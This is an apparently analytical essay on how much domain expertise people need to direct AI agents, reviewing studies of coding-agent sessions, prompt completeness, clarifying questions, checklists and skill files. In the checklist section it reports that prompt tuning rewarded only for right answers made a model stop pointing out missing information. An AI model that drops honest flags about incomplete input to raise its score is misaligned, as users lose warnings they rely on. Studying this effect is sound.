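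Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital*, disputes the history behind the original study, in which Brusoni and colleagues linked looser ties between engine makers and suppliers to the arrival of digital controls in the early 1980s. Mukai points out that some digital technology arrived earlier, and that engines advanced in the 1960s and 1970s, controls in the 1980s, and engines again in the 1990s. He concludes that this history doesn't fit their explanation that ties loosened because engines and controls changed at an even rate or affected each other predictably. His objection weakens the explanation of why companies organized themselves as they did more than it weakens the finding that they kept knowledge of the components they bought.

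Most of the analyst's calls are like buying personal computer parts. Collecting German and Dutch sales figures needs no new method, and the results fit together if every call uses the same definition. The growth estimate is more like a car, because it mixes sales, subsidies and her assumptions, and a small change in one can alter how much another matters. She needs to know much more about how that estimate works than about how a model finds a number in a document.

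### The cost of explaining the business

Software companies often outsourced programming to suppliers in countries with lower wages, and some of these projects saved much less than the difference in wages suggested. In *Explaining Variations in Client Extra Costs between Software Projects Offshored to India*, Dibbern, Winkler and Heinzl (2008) compared six projects at a large German financial company. After signing the contract, the company had extra costs for specifying requirements and design, passing knowledge to the supplier, monitoring the work, and coordinating it. A programmer's hourly rate doesn't include these costs, much as the fee for the analyst's AI calls doesn't include her own hours.

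The extra costs were much higher in projects that needed knowledge specific to the client, such as how its business processes and older software worked. General programming knowledge added less to the costs because the suppliers already had it. Both sides could be honest and competent and still spend weeks explaining things, and the extra costs mostly didn't come from suppliers taking advantage of the client. Suppliers who had worked for the client before needed less explanation, but their experience didn't eliminate the whole difference in cost.

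Six projects at one company are too few to show how large such costs usually are, but they suggest that a client's most valuable knowledge may be about its own affairs. The German company needed people who understood its processes well enough to explain them, and it couldn't hire those people from anyone else. It didn't need to program better than its suppliers. Wentworth's comparison obscures this because the client in the video seems to know nothing, whereas a real client often knows things that the best expert doesn't.

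### Learning to talk like a practitioner

In 2002, Collins and Robert Evans used the term interactional expertise for a kind of knowledge between knowing a subject from outside and being able to do the work. A sociologist who begins to study plumbers has no expertise in plumbing. After a long time among them, she asks better questions, follows their jokes and arguments, and may eventually answer questions about plumbing as a plumber would, but she still can't install central heating. Collins and Evans call the plumbers' ability to do the work contributory expertise.

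If such fluency exists, Graham's managers could learn to tell good designers from bad ones by talking with designers for long enough, without becoming designers themselves. Some people whose job is to judge others' work already depend on this fluency. Scientists who review grant applications often come from neighboring fields, and heads of large scientific projects work hard to learn the language of specialties they have never practiced.

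A lack of the knowledge that comes from talking with experts mattered in the British press's coverage of the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Many newspapers reported claims that the vaccine was dangerous as one side of an open debate, which gave the claims more credibility than most scientists thought they deserved. In the later stages, general news reporters often wrote these stories, while specialist health and science reporters no longer found the claims credible. The specialist reporters couldn't have run a vaccine trial, but they had spent years talking with people who did.

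According to Collins and Evans, interactional expertise has to come from conversation, not from books alone. Acquiring it takes less effort than learning to do the work, but it may still take years. It also may not be enough for every client. Collins and Evans count it as knowing the language of a practice, but Prencipe's engine makers apparently needed to understand components well enough to test them. It is uncertain whether someone could become fluent in the language of a practice by talking with a language model. Collins and Thorne would say that they couldn't at a research front, where much of what matters passes between colleagues in private.

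### Leaving the decision until later

A client also needs to know less at the start if she keeps the right to decide later. Simon described this advantage in *A Formal Theory of the Employment Relationship* (1951). In a sales contract, the buyer pays for something both sides specified in advance. In an employment contract, the worker agrees to do whatever the employer chooses from a range of acceptable tasks, and the employer chooses once she knows more.

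Suppose a company will need either a market report or a set of product descriptions next month, with equal chances. The one it needs will be worth 10 units and the other 2. If it orders the report now, it will get 6 units on average. If it hires someone and waits to see what it needs, it gets 10. Employment is then better as long as the worker asks less than 4 extra units for agreeing to do whichever task the company chooses. The worker will ask for little if she doesn't much mind which task she gets, and the advantage disappears if the company already knows what it will want. Simon's reasoning explains why firms employ people for work they can't yet describe, and simply buy things they can specify, such as screws.

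A short AI call is like a sales contract in that the instruction has to contain everything the call needs, and the call is over before the analyst changes her mind. But another call costs a few cents and takes a minute, so she can order a report section, see what is wrong with it, and order a better one. This gives her much of the flexibility that Simon attributed to employment, without paying anyone to wait for orders. Unlike with an employee, though, she has to write down last month's corrections if she wants them applied to new work.

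The employer in Simon's account still has to recognize what she needs when the time comes. A client who decides later has seen more by then, and many people find this easier because they can choose between two drafts when they couldn't have described either. But a client who can't see what is wrong with a draft gains nothing by waiting. Being able to redo the work easily helps the analyst with the layout of the joint sales table, but it won't reveal the French shipments to someone who doesn't suspect them.

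### What can be left to the worker

The client has to know what the work is for. Nobody else can supply this, and even a good expert may solve the wrong problem without it. The motor maker's sales manager may know the purpose better than the analyst does, since he knows what the factory can build and which customers have asked for a motor.

He also has to understand how the parts affect each other. He can probably learn that growth depends on subsidies, and that subsidies depend on whether the rules cover the motor, without being able to estimate the growth himself. He doesn't need to know what happens inside each part if the effects are simple, but he needs to know more about it when they are hard to predict, as between a car's body and engine.

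The hardest thing for him to learn is what failure looks like. He may not know that the French growth figure, or a company's own market share figure, needs checking. The analyst learned these signs by doing the work for ten years, which is the best argument for the skill claim. ONR's rule suggests that other people can learn such signs if an organization trains them and doesn't rely on one person.

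The client can leave much else to the worker, including the choice of method, the use of tools, and the general trade knowledge that any competent supplier has. These make up a large part of most jobs, which is why an operator can judge a safety analysis it couldn't have written. The sales manager could probably run most of the twenty calls if the analyst spent an afternoon showing him what she would question in the joint table, though he would still want her to read the growth estimate.

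## How much expertise do people need to direct an AI well?

The claim that a sales manager could run most of the analyst's calls after an afternoon's briefing is a guess about an invented person, but AI companies have records of real people with very different amounts of knowledge directing AI systems. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. In a session, the user types an instruction, the agent works and reports back, and the user types another. A typical session had about four such turns, and each instruction set off about ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command.

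Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and answered set questions about them, and Anthropic's researchers saw only totals over many users. For one question, the model listed every meaningful decision in a session and attributed it to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) but only 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run). Someone who divides a task among short AI calls would probably make a larger share of both, because they also decide the order of the steps and what each call receives.

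### Rating expertise and success from transcripts

The model rated each user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the user framed directions, what the user asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. The rating didn't depend on job title. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used the programming language Python is an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a Python script must enforce and catches the case it gets wrong at the end of the month. A senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust is a beginner.

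The model also judged from the whole transcript whether users had fully or partly achieved their goals. Anthropic counted a success as verified only if the transcript also contained hard evidence, such as passing tests, a saved code change that matched the work, or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Outcome | Novice | Intermediate to expert |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% |
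| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60% | 80–81% |

Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate. Novices also gave up more easily. When a session ran into trouble, such as a failed test or repeated attempts at the same thing, 19% of novices' sessions failed without producing any code, compared with 5 to 7% of everyone else's.

To get these figures, Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated price on a freelance market, and separated users with software-related jobs from the rest. Without such adjustments, an expert's instruction typically set off 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, while a novice's set off five actions and 600 words. Once Anthropic held the type and value of the work, the month, the occupation and the model family constant, each step up the expertise scale added only 9% more actions and 13% more output.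 Over the four steps from novice to expert, the adjusted increase is 1.4 times the actions and 1.6 times the output, compared with 2.4 and 5.3 times before adjustment. Most of the raw gap therefore reflects differences in the work people brought and in who they were.

Anthropic could infer an occupation in about 70% of sessions. It told the model not to treat coding as evidence of a coding job, so a lawyer who builds a script to find missing clauses in contracts counted as a legal worker. In sessions that produced code, software workers reached verified success 34% of the time and everyone else 29%. On the looser measure, the figures were 89% and 88%. Each of the ten largest occupational groups came within seven points of software workers on verified success, and managers did slightly better than software workers. Being able to write code seems to matter little here. But a lawyer who uses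 a coding agent isn't a typical lawyer, and she has probably picked a job she thinks it can do, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a randomly chosen lawyer would do.

### Knowledge or good instructions?

Framing directions precisely is nearly the same as writing a good specification. The rating therefore depends partly on the instructions themselves, and the link between expertise and success may partly mean that good instructions work better than bad ones. The market analyst, despite her ten years in the trade, would get a low rating if she typed "find German cargo bike sales" on a hurried morning. A trainee who pasted in her five-part instruction would get a high one. If precise wording is enough, a firm choosing a decomposer can give a trainee a template, but if success depends on the knowledge behind the wording, the template will stop working when the market changes, such as when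 French dealers start filling their warehouses.

The other two signals have problems too. A request that rests on a misunderstanding, which Claude then corrects, both lowers the user's rating and makes success less likely. Asking Claude to run tests may raise the user's rating, and tests that pass also provide the evidence that verified success requires. Suppose novices and experts both got what they wanted in 80% of sessions, but left hard evidence in 19% and 41% of those successes. Verified success would then be 15% for novices and 33% for experts, which matches Anthropic's figures even though both groups succeeded equally often. That can't be the whole explanation, because novices also did worse on the looser measure, which requires no hard evidence. They failed outright in 23% of sessions, compared with 8 or 9% for users rated intermediate or higher.

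The same model made both ratings from the same text, so a user who sounded confident and articulate may have scored higher on both. Anthropic checked some of the labels against automatic software records, which showed code changes in more than 90% of the sessions labeled as creating or changing code. A strong reference model also agreed with the labels in most sessions. Anthropic thinks many sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to be a definitive check. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) compared a model's readings of transcripts with people's, but only for how long the work would have taken without AI. On average, the model's estimates were within a factor of two to three of 34 human estimates. That may be accurate enough to compare large groups, but it is imprecise for a single session.

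Hard evidence can also mislead. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four active maintainers of open-source projects reviewed pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes to a program, that AI agents had written and that had passed SWE-bench's tests. The maintainers would not have merged many of them. Anthropic couldn't observe whether anyone later used the code from its sessions.

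Anthropic also sells the product it studied, and it suits the company if coding agents reward knowledgeable workers instead of replacing them. Outsiders can't read the private transcripts, but they could repeat part of the analysis on SWE-chat, a public collection of coding sessions, because Anthropic published the full text of its classification instructions.

Anthropic also excluded the sessions that most resemble short, bounded calls, in which a user ran a single prompt without a conversation or another program ran the agent. In a conversation, a user who forgot to exclude pedal-only bikes can say so after seeing the first table. Someone who has written twenty instructions in advance finds such a mistake later, so expertise may matter more for her than it did for the users in the sample. Only 13% of the sessions produced analysis or prose, the kind of work that goes into a market report.

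Novices may also look more successful than they are. If a novice accepts a faulty program and thanks Claude, the thanks can count as evidence of success, while an expert who notices the fault and complains adds to the evidence of failure. Measuring how often novices accept bad work requires examining the work itself.

### Twenty professionals and a misleading result

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) studied 20 professionals at a large technology company, five each from design, product management, software engineering and data science. All of them used the same agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to build a model that predicts whether an employee will leave the company. A major American company had used this task in hiring data scientists.

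The data set doesn't record who left, as the task description states, so somebody has to construct a stand-in. Without further guidance, the agent makes one from the same columns it uses for its predictions. For instance, it might count employees with few meetings as leavers and then predict who leaves from the number of meetings. The predictions would match the stand-in almost perfectly but reveal nothing about who really leaves. Data scientists call this error label leakage. In trial runs, models with this flaw scored about 90% accuracy or more, which made the error look like a success.

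Participants had 30 minutes with the agent and thought aloud while Ma and colleagues recorded their screens. Eight participants counted as experts (five data scientists, two product managers and one engineer) and twelve as novices, based on a questionnaire about their experience, practice and confidence in data science. The table groups the participants by how they began. Completeness measures whether the notebook, a document that combines code, results and text, contained everything the task required, and validity measures whether its reasoning was sound.

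| How they began | People | Of whom experts | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the task description into the agent | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and divided the task | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |

Four of the eight experts divided the task, but only one of the twelve novices did. Those four experts were also the only participants who gave the agent critical guidance on its work. Nine others, six of them novices, reviewed it superficially. One novice, a designer, sent only two instructions. He pasted in the task description and asked for a plan, then asked whether the prototype met all the requirements. His notebook was complete, but he scored zero on questions about how his own model worked. A data scientist who scored 100% on those questions had finished one-eighth of the notebook.

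As a group, the experts understood their work better than the novices (51% to 22%), and their notebooks scored higher for validity (59% to 50%). But the novices' notebooks were about 15 points more complete. People who knew the field were much more likely to divide the work, which left most of the product unfinished after half an hour. The company's job applicants had several days, and Ma and colleagues didn't test whether the people who divided the task would have caught up with more time.

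Expertise helped little with the most important error, the leak. Fifteen notebooks contained a trained model, six by experts and nine by novices. Four of the experts' notebooks and seven of the novices' had the leak, and none of those 11 participants noticed it. The only two participants who recognized or avoided the problem were data scientists. Three of the eight experts scored zero on understanding. One of them had split the work among three subagents, extra copies of the agent that each take part of a job, and ran out of time to review the result.

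The participants then did two exercises without AI, and some errors were hard to find there too. Seventy percent noticed that an analysis had wrongly left out people who didn't use the software under study. Nobody noticed that a passage explained what a negative correlation would mean when the correlation in the results was −0.005, or practically zero. Readers tend to catch mistakes that are stated outright but rarely notice when a sentence doesn't match its own numbers. The analyst makes this kind of check when she compares sales figures with the original documents.

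The study also gives reason to doubt two of the signs of success that Anthropic relied on, a language model's judgment and the user's own. A language model first graded the notebooks, and human experts had to correct 15 of its 160 scores, mostly on an item where it sometimes missed the leak. Participants who said beforehand that they trusted AI more were also more confident in their results (a correlation of 0.68). Their notebooks weren't better, though, so a user's statement that a result is right is weak evidence that it is.

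Ma and colleagues present their findings as hypotheses because they studied only 20 people from one company, who did a single task and rated their own expertise. The nine-point difference in validity could easily be due to chance. The difference in how people worked is larger and resembles what Wentworth would expect of clients who can't see what is wrong.

### What beginners leave out

Precise instructions depend on knowing which facts to include, but students who had trouble getting code from a language model told earlier researchers that they lacked the technical vocabulary. In *Substance Beats Style*, Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this was the problem or whether the students had left out information the model needed.

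The study used 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had each taken one programming course. A student saw a few examples of what a small program should return and described the program in words. A model wrote the code from the description without seeing the examples, and an automatic test showed whether it worked. The student could then revise the description or give up. In one problem, the program had to add up a grocery bill with sales tax. One student explained the arithmetic correctly, but the code failed the test until the student added that the result should have no more than two decimal places.

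To test vocabulary, Lucchetti and colleagues replaced technical terms in the prompts with other words that students use, and students' words with the technical terms, then had two later models write code from each version. Some wrong terms lowered the success rate. For example, calling a list a "set" did so, probably because a set is a different type of data. But replacing students' loose terms with the correct ones did not reliably improve the results.

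To test whether missing information affected success, experienced teachers listed the facts that each description needed, usually three to six, and marked which ones the students had included. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained all the facts, compared with 40% when at least one was missing. The 40% includes some prompts that passed only because they listed the expected answers.

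Students who left something out often didn't realize it. Some went in circles, changing their prompts but getting a result they had already seen. These students solved the problem 30% of the time, compared with 72% for the others. Most edits in these circles only reworded the prompt, even though 90% involved a missing fact. Students who escaped usually did so by adding a fact or more detail.

The teachers drew up their lists partly by looking at what successful prompts contained, which accounts for some of the gap between 86% and 40%. The data come from early 2023, and the model the students used is now very old. A current agent would probably round a grocery bill without being told, and would check its work against the examples if it could see them. Still, the students' difficulty is informative because they knew how to work out a grocery bill and could see that the right total was 15.44.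 Better vocabulary wouldn't have helped them. They hadn't yet learned that someone has to decide how a program should round.

This fits Anthropic's finding that people outside software do nearly as well as programmers, but it complicates the conclusion that domain knowledge is what counts. The accountant in Anthropic's example knew her reconciliation rules and also thought to state them, which someone with the same knowledge could fail to do.

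### Competence or mastery

Anthropic concludes that a working grasp of a domain brings most of the benefit and that deep specialization adds only a little. The evidence is firmer for part of this than for the rest. The comparison between occupations is fairly good evidence that people can direct a coding agent without being able to write the code, at least among those who chose to use one. It doesn't depend on how precisely anyone wrote their instructions, and the gap stayed at about five points for seven months while success rates rose in both groups.

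The claim that competence is nearly as good as mastery is less certain. Experts may attempt harder tasks within the same price band. In sessions that ran into trouble, the estimated value of the work roughly doubled from the bottom of the expertise scale to the top. On the looser measure of success, intermediate users already reached 91%, which left experts little room to do better. Some experts may be missing from the records because they find that explaining their work takes too long, like the Anthropic employee who preferred to do such tasks himself. If experts notice more faults, their transcripts will also contain more complaints about work that less knowledgeable users would have accepted.

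Mastery could matter in tasks like Ma and colleagues', where competence was enough to produce a notebook that looked finished, but only two of the 20 professionals, both experienced data scientists, recognized why the accuracy was too good. Of the analyst's calls, the growth estimate is the most likely to need such a person, because a wrong answer there can look as plausible as a right one.

### Learning the work while an AI does it

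Even if competence is enough, people still have to acquire it, and many do so through work they could now give to AI calls. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on this. According to a summary on the site Engineer's Codex, 52 professional Python programmers completed a task with Trio, a collection of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. None had used Trio before. Half had a chat assistant running GPT-4o, and the other half had only web search and the documentation.

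All of them then took a quiz on ideas they had used a few minutes earlier. The group with AI averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary of the experiment. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails, which is the part closest to checking an AI's results. The group with AI finished in about 23 minutes and the other in about 25, a difference that could be due to chance. Anthropic published this result although it reflects poorly on products like its own, which slightly eases the worry that the company reports only convenient findings.

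Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, questions whether the study proves, as many readers concluded, that AI makes people slower and dumber. The programmers were new to the material and took a quiz minutes after a short task, so the experiment gives evidence that people learn less when AI does the work, but not that they lose what they already know. The analyst, with ten years in the trade, may keep her judgment while she runs AI calls. A junior colleague who starts with calls is at greater risk of not developing that judgment.

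How people use AI probably matters too. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Shen & Tamkin (2026) on "How AI impacts skill formation"*, notes that some participants had the assistant write the code and pasted it in without asking about it. A decomposer who writes specifications and checks results against their sources is more involved than that. In Ma and colleagues' study, all seven people who ended their sessions with a real understanding of the work had asked questions or given critical guidance.

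*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews trials with mixed results. Among about a thousand high-school students, access to a GPT-4 tutor improved performance on math practice problems by 48%. When the students later took an exam without it, they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. In another trial, 968 people practiced empathic communication themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by about one standard deviation, a large effect. The difference may come from whether people do the practice themselves, but these trials randomized which tool people received, not how they thought while using it.

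None of these trials followed people for years or tested whether they became better or worse at writing specifications. The analyst learned by compiling tables herself that shipments run ahead of sales, and a trainee who only receives finished tables has fewer chances to learn it. The consultancy could have the trainee compile the French figures by hand before seeing what the call returned, but those hours would then count toward the time the divided workflow takes.

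## Can the AI draw the specification out of the person?

A trainee who hasn't compiled enough sales tables to know what an instruction must mention might still write a good one if asked the right questions. An AI model can ask the questions. It can also work from a checklist, read know-how that an expert wrote down for an earlier job, or infer a method from examples of an expert's work. The person who divides the task would then write less, but would have more questions to answer and more of the model's work to approve.

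### Agents that can ask

When an instruction in AM-Bench was incomplete, the agent had nobody to ask. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave agents a user who answers questions. They took tasks with complete instructions from three existing benchmarks, which cover software repairs, office work in a simulated company, and jobs that require choosing among many connected tools. A language model split each instruction into pieces and labeled each piece as a goal, limit, input or context. It also estimated how much the task depended on each piece and how easily an agent could guess it. Pu and colleagues then deleted one or two pieces, favoring important ones that were hard to guess, and gave agents the shortened instructions to see how the deletion affected their work.

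They discarded cases where the deletion left a different but sensible task. For example, deleting the ages from a request for all users aged 18 to 34 leaves a request for all users, and an agent has no reason to ask about the missing ages. This keeps the experiment clean, but it leaves out a common and dangerous kind of request: an incomplete one that looks complete, such as "Find German cargo bike sales."

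The final set had 285 tasks. Another language model played the user and had the original instruction. It answered questions about the deleted pieces and told the agent to use its own judgment on everything else. The table gives the share of tool-use tasks that each of four of the five models solved in at least one of three runs.

| Model | Complete instruction (%) | Pieces deleted (%) | Pieces deleted, agent can ask (%) | Runs in which it asked (%) |
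|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 47 | 78 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100 | 42 | 74 | 97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 39 | 71 | 73 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93 | 44 | 65 | 50 |

Some scores start at 100 because Pu and colleagues had picked tasks that three of their models could solve. Asking recovered 43% to 67% of what each model had lost, even though the simulated user knew every deleted detail. Many agents didn't ask, and others packed several questions into one. On the office tasks, which the models often failed even with complete instructions, asking added only 4 to 7 points. On the software repairs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and gained nothing, but it had outscored the other models without help, probably because an agent can look up much of what it needs in the code. Newer models have replaced all of these, so the pattern matters more than the exact scores.

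Answering the AI's questions takes the user's time. On the tool-use tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 186 questions in 300 runs and solved 32 more tasks out of 100, or about six questions for each extra task. GPT-5.2 made the same gain with roughly 500 questions, or about 16 for each extra task. If each answer takes two minutes, an extra solved task takes about 12 minutes of the user's time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about half an hour with GPT-5.2.

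Pu and colleagues also told Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about how busy the user was. Here they measured the gain in the average share of each task's checkpoints that the agent passed.

| What the agent knew about the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain from asking (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
| Busy with other work but available | 241 | 23.8 |
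| Very busy, to interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 |

The agent asked the very busy user less than half as many questions as the waiting one, and kept about two-thirds of the gain. It also asked more often when the missing information was critical than when it could guess it. Telling an agent when to interrupt therefore works fairly well, but an agent that avoids interrupting people will guess more often.

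When the AI asks questions, the user doesn't have to notice what is missing, but she still has to know the answers and check the result. The simulated user always had the right answer, because somebody had already written it in the original instruction. A real user may not know the answer, or may answer carelessly.

### Ten questions about the market report

Some models return a result without asking anything. *Human-AI Collaboration* recommends telling such a model to ask questions until it has enough information. Suppose the analyst with the cargo-bike report describes the report in a paragraph and asks the model for ten questions before she writes any instructions. The exchange might go like this.

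| Question | What the analyst does |
|---|---|
| Do pedal-only bikes count? | Answers no |
| Which years should the figures cover? | Answers 2021 to 2025 |
| Should sales be in bikes or in revenue? | Answers bikes |
| Which competitors need a profile? | Names six |
| How long should the report be? | Answers thirty pages |
| Who will read it? | Answers the client's board, mostly engineers |
| Do all three national associations count bikes sold to riders? | Reads their notes and calls the French one |
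| When do the current subsidies end? | Looks it up, or gives the question to another call |
| How many motors a year could the client supply? | Asks the client's sales manager |
| How cautious should the recommendation be? | Answers "fairly", and will know better when she reads a draft |

The first six answers take her about five minutes. She would have written most of them into her instructions anyway, so they save her little thought. The question about the associations is more useful than the other nine together, because it would have uncovered the French shipments before any AI call used them. A model could plausibly ask it, since published reports often discuss the difference between shipments and sales. But somebody still has to phone the association, and the question doesn't make that any faster.

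Nobody asked whether the client's database counts returned motors as sold, or whether the chairman has lost money when a subsidy was withdrawn. Such a loss could lead him to reject a recommendation that depends on German subsidies. A model has no reason to ask about either. It could finish with "Is there anything else I should know?", but the analyst would still have to work out what to tell it, as she did before the exchange began.

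A trainee would gain more from the ten questions than the analyst does, because he would learn from them what to find out. He would also be more likely to confidently answer yes to the seventh, since the question contains no sign that the associations' headlines can mislead.

### Checklists made from finished work

General guides to writing instructions tell people to be specific, which doesn't help someone who can't see what she has left out. Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis (2026), in *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization*, tried to generate a more useful checklist for each type of task. They started with incomplete requests and their correct answers. One model used a request, its answer and a draft checklist to write a complete version of the request. A program rejected versions that copied too much of the answer. A second model worked from the rewritten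 request alone, and a program scored its result. Another procedure used the scores to revise the checklist, and the cycle repeated.

The checklist for small programs has the user state, among other things, whether a function changes its inputs, whether the order of the results matters, and what should happen when a list is empty. The students Lucchetti and colleagues studied, who knew that a grocery bill has two decimal places but didn't say so, might have benefited from such a list. The table shows the percentage of correct results when GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, was the solver.

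| Request the solver received | School math | Medical questions | Small programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete | 1.1 | 87.7 | 33.9 |
| Incomplete, with automatically tuned instructions | 1.2 | 87.9 | 34.1 |
| Rewritten without the checklist | 8.9 | 74.9 | 49.7 |
| Rewritten with the checklist | 90.6 | 90.4 | 87.6 |
| Complete original | 96.4 | 98.6 | 77.0 |

Richter and colleagues conclude from the second row that nobody can recover missing information without the user. Automatic tuning searches for general instructions that raise a model's score, but no general instruction contains the number missing from a particular math problem. In school math, the untuned model correctly declined to answer 94.6% of the incomplete problems. After tuning, it declined only 15.8% and was correct no more often. Rewarding only right answers when tuning instructions may therefore make a model less likely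 to point out that something is missing.

The conclusion is too broad for the medical questions, though. The solver got 87.7% of them right from incomplete requests, so its own knowledge made up for most of the missing information.

Real users probably wouldn't see such large gains from the checklist. Richter and colleagues didn't test any, and the model that stood in for the user was given the correct answer. A client who wants a growth estimate doesn't already have the right one, and may not know some of the facts it depends on. The checklist also did better than the complete original descriptions of the small programs, perhaps because those were vague, or perhaps because the writer model passed on hints from the solutions.

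The AI can also use a checklist to ask questions. When Richter and colleagues gave the list to the solver, it asked the user about missing items, and after ten turns its success rate had risen by about 33 points on the small programs and 14 on school math. This spares the user much of the work of thinking of what to state. Somebody still has to supply the solved examples and a way to score them, which is easy for school math and hard for market reports. The analyst's firm could derive a checklist from a few dozen old reports, but a person would have to judge whether each item had made the reports better.

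### Know-how kept in files

If someone has already written down how to do a kind of task, the analyst can attach the file instead of explaining the task again. Agents now commonly use "skills", folders of written instructions and sometimes scripts or reference documents. The agent sees a short description of each skill and opens the folder if it seems relevant.

In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of model and harness on 87 professional tasks, most of which would take a specialist one to four hours. With skills written by people, the average success rate rose from 33.9% to 50.5%. On a task that involved identifying river stations at risk of flooding, agents without the skill usually tried their own statistical methods and succeeded 1.9% of the time. With a skill that gave the US Geological Survey's standard method, which is public, and instructions for running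 it, they succeeded 68.5% of the time. The average gain was largest in the natural sciences, at 28.8 percentage points, compared with 11.6 in software engineering, where models already know more of the usual procedures.

The average gain somewhat overstates how much skills usually help, because Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks if skills made no measurable difference and chose skills of much better quality than the typical published one. The gain also doesn't account for the hours people spent writing the skills.

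Longer skill files didn't produce larger gains. Tasks with one to three skills gained 18 to 19 points, those with four or more gained about 10, and the five tasks with the longest documentation gained almost nothing. Skills also made results worse on 13 tasks, typically by prescribing a complicated procedure where a simple one would have worked. An expert who writes a skill therefore has to know when her method doesn't apply, and experts often leave out such decisions when they explain their work.

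Li and colleagues also had three of the agents write their own skill files in one session and use them in a fresh one. The agents scored 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills, while human-written skills raised the same agents' scores by 18 to 25 points. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, cites an earlier edition of the benchmark with a loss of only 1.3 points, so the true size is uncertain. Some of the loss was unrelated to the files' contents, because in 10 of 12 runs that Li and colleagues examined with two of the agents, the second session never opened the files.

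When a session did use the skill files, mistakes in them carried through to the results. In one task, the agent had to calculate an object's mass from a 3D scan. The model-written skill gave the scan's units as millimeters and included a script to convert them. Two runs used the script without checking the units and got a mass wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-written skill warned against assuming millimeters. Ten days later, the benchmark's maintainers changed the test to accept the millimeter reading as well, so the task apparently hadn't specified the units. Whoever wrote the human skill knew which units the scan used, which the scan file alone didn't establish.

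Agents can improve the files if they get a score after each attempt. *SkillAxe* (2026) reports that one round of evaluation-guided revision closed 47 to 67% of the gap between model-written and human-written skills. In *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), an agent tried out candidate skills, studied the failures and revised. It reached 60.7% on 83 of the SkillsBench tasks, compared with 56.4% for the human-written skills. This is good evidence that people don't always have to write the know-how themselves. But each attempt needed a score from an automatic test, and a person had to write that test and know what counted as right. In the analyst's work, the sales tables come closest to having such a test.

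Someone also has to choose among the files. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) reports that agents performed substantially worse when they had to find useful skills themselves in a collection of about 34,000, even when it contained good ones.

Programmers keep a similar file, often named AGENTS.md, that describes a software project to coding agents. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four agents on 300 repairs from well-known projects and 138 tasks from 12 less familiar ones whose developers had written such files. Compared with having no file, model-written files lowered the success rate by 0.5 points on the first set and 2 points on the second, and developer-written files raised it by 2.4 points. None of these differences was statistically significant, but the developers' files did significantly better than the models'.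 Both kinds raised the cost of a run by about a fifth. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) mentions another study in which the files saved time and tokens, so the effect on cost isn't settled.

The agents did follow the files. They used a project's own tools about 2.5 times per task when the file mentioned them and almost never otherwise. Most files also contained an overview of the project, but the overviews didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner, since agents can read the project themselves. Gloaguen and colleagues advise developers to write only what the project doesn't already say, such as unusual conventions. This advice fits the gains in SkillsBench, where the skills mostly supplied things agents didn't work out on their own.

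The experiment probably understates how much a good file can help. Many of the original requests in the 12 smaller projects were too vague to test, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite them as detailed descriptions based on the finished change. The agents therefore had a full specification before they opened the file. The automatic tests also checked whether the change worked, so they would often miss violations of the conventions that developers write these files to protect.

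### Learning from observed work

The analyst might avoid writing any instructions if a model could watch her work. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) describes a system from the authors' start-up, Pheo, that begins by observing a professional and then drafts work for her to review. It stores her corrections and consults them when it drafts again. For each skill separately, the system can gain independence if she corrects it less often than before and explicitly agrees, and it loses independence automatically if corrections become frequent again.

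Weber and Taneja acknowledge that many different methods fit any limited set of observations. Suppose the analyst's choice to use or reject a sales figure depends on four yes-or-no facts: whether it comes from a trade association, is the lowest available, is recent, and counts bikes. These facts combine into 16 kinds of figure, so there are 2¹⁶, or 65,536, possible rules for which kinds to use. If three old reports show her decisions on three of those kinds, 2¹³, or 8,192, rules still fit everything she did.

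Most of those rules are absurd, and a model trained on other analysts' reports would ignore them, but several sensible ones could remain. If she used the association's figure in all three reports and it was also the lowest each time, she may trust associations or she may prefer cautious numbers. The model could ask her whether she would use an association's figure that was higher than the others. Her answer would be more informative than ten more reports in which the association's figure was also the lowest, but the model has to recognize that its evidence is ambiguous. The tutoring study by Cho and colleagues used 700 conversations, which would resolve many such ambiguities.

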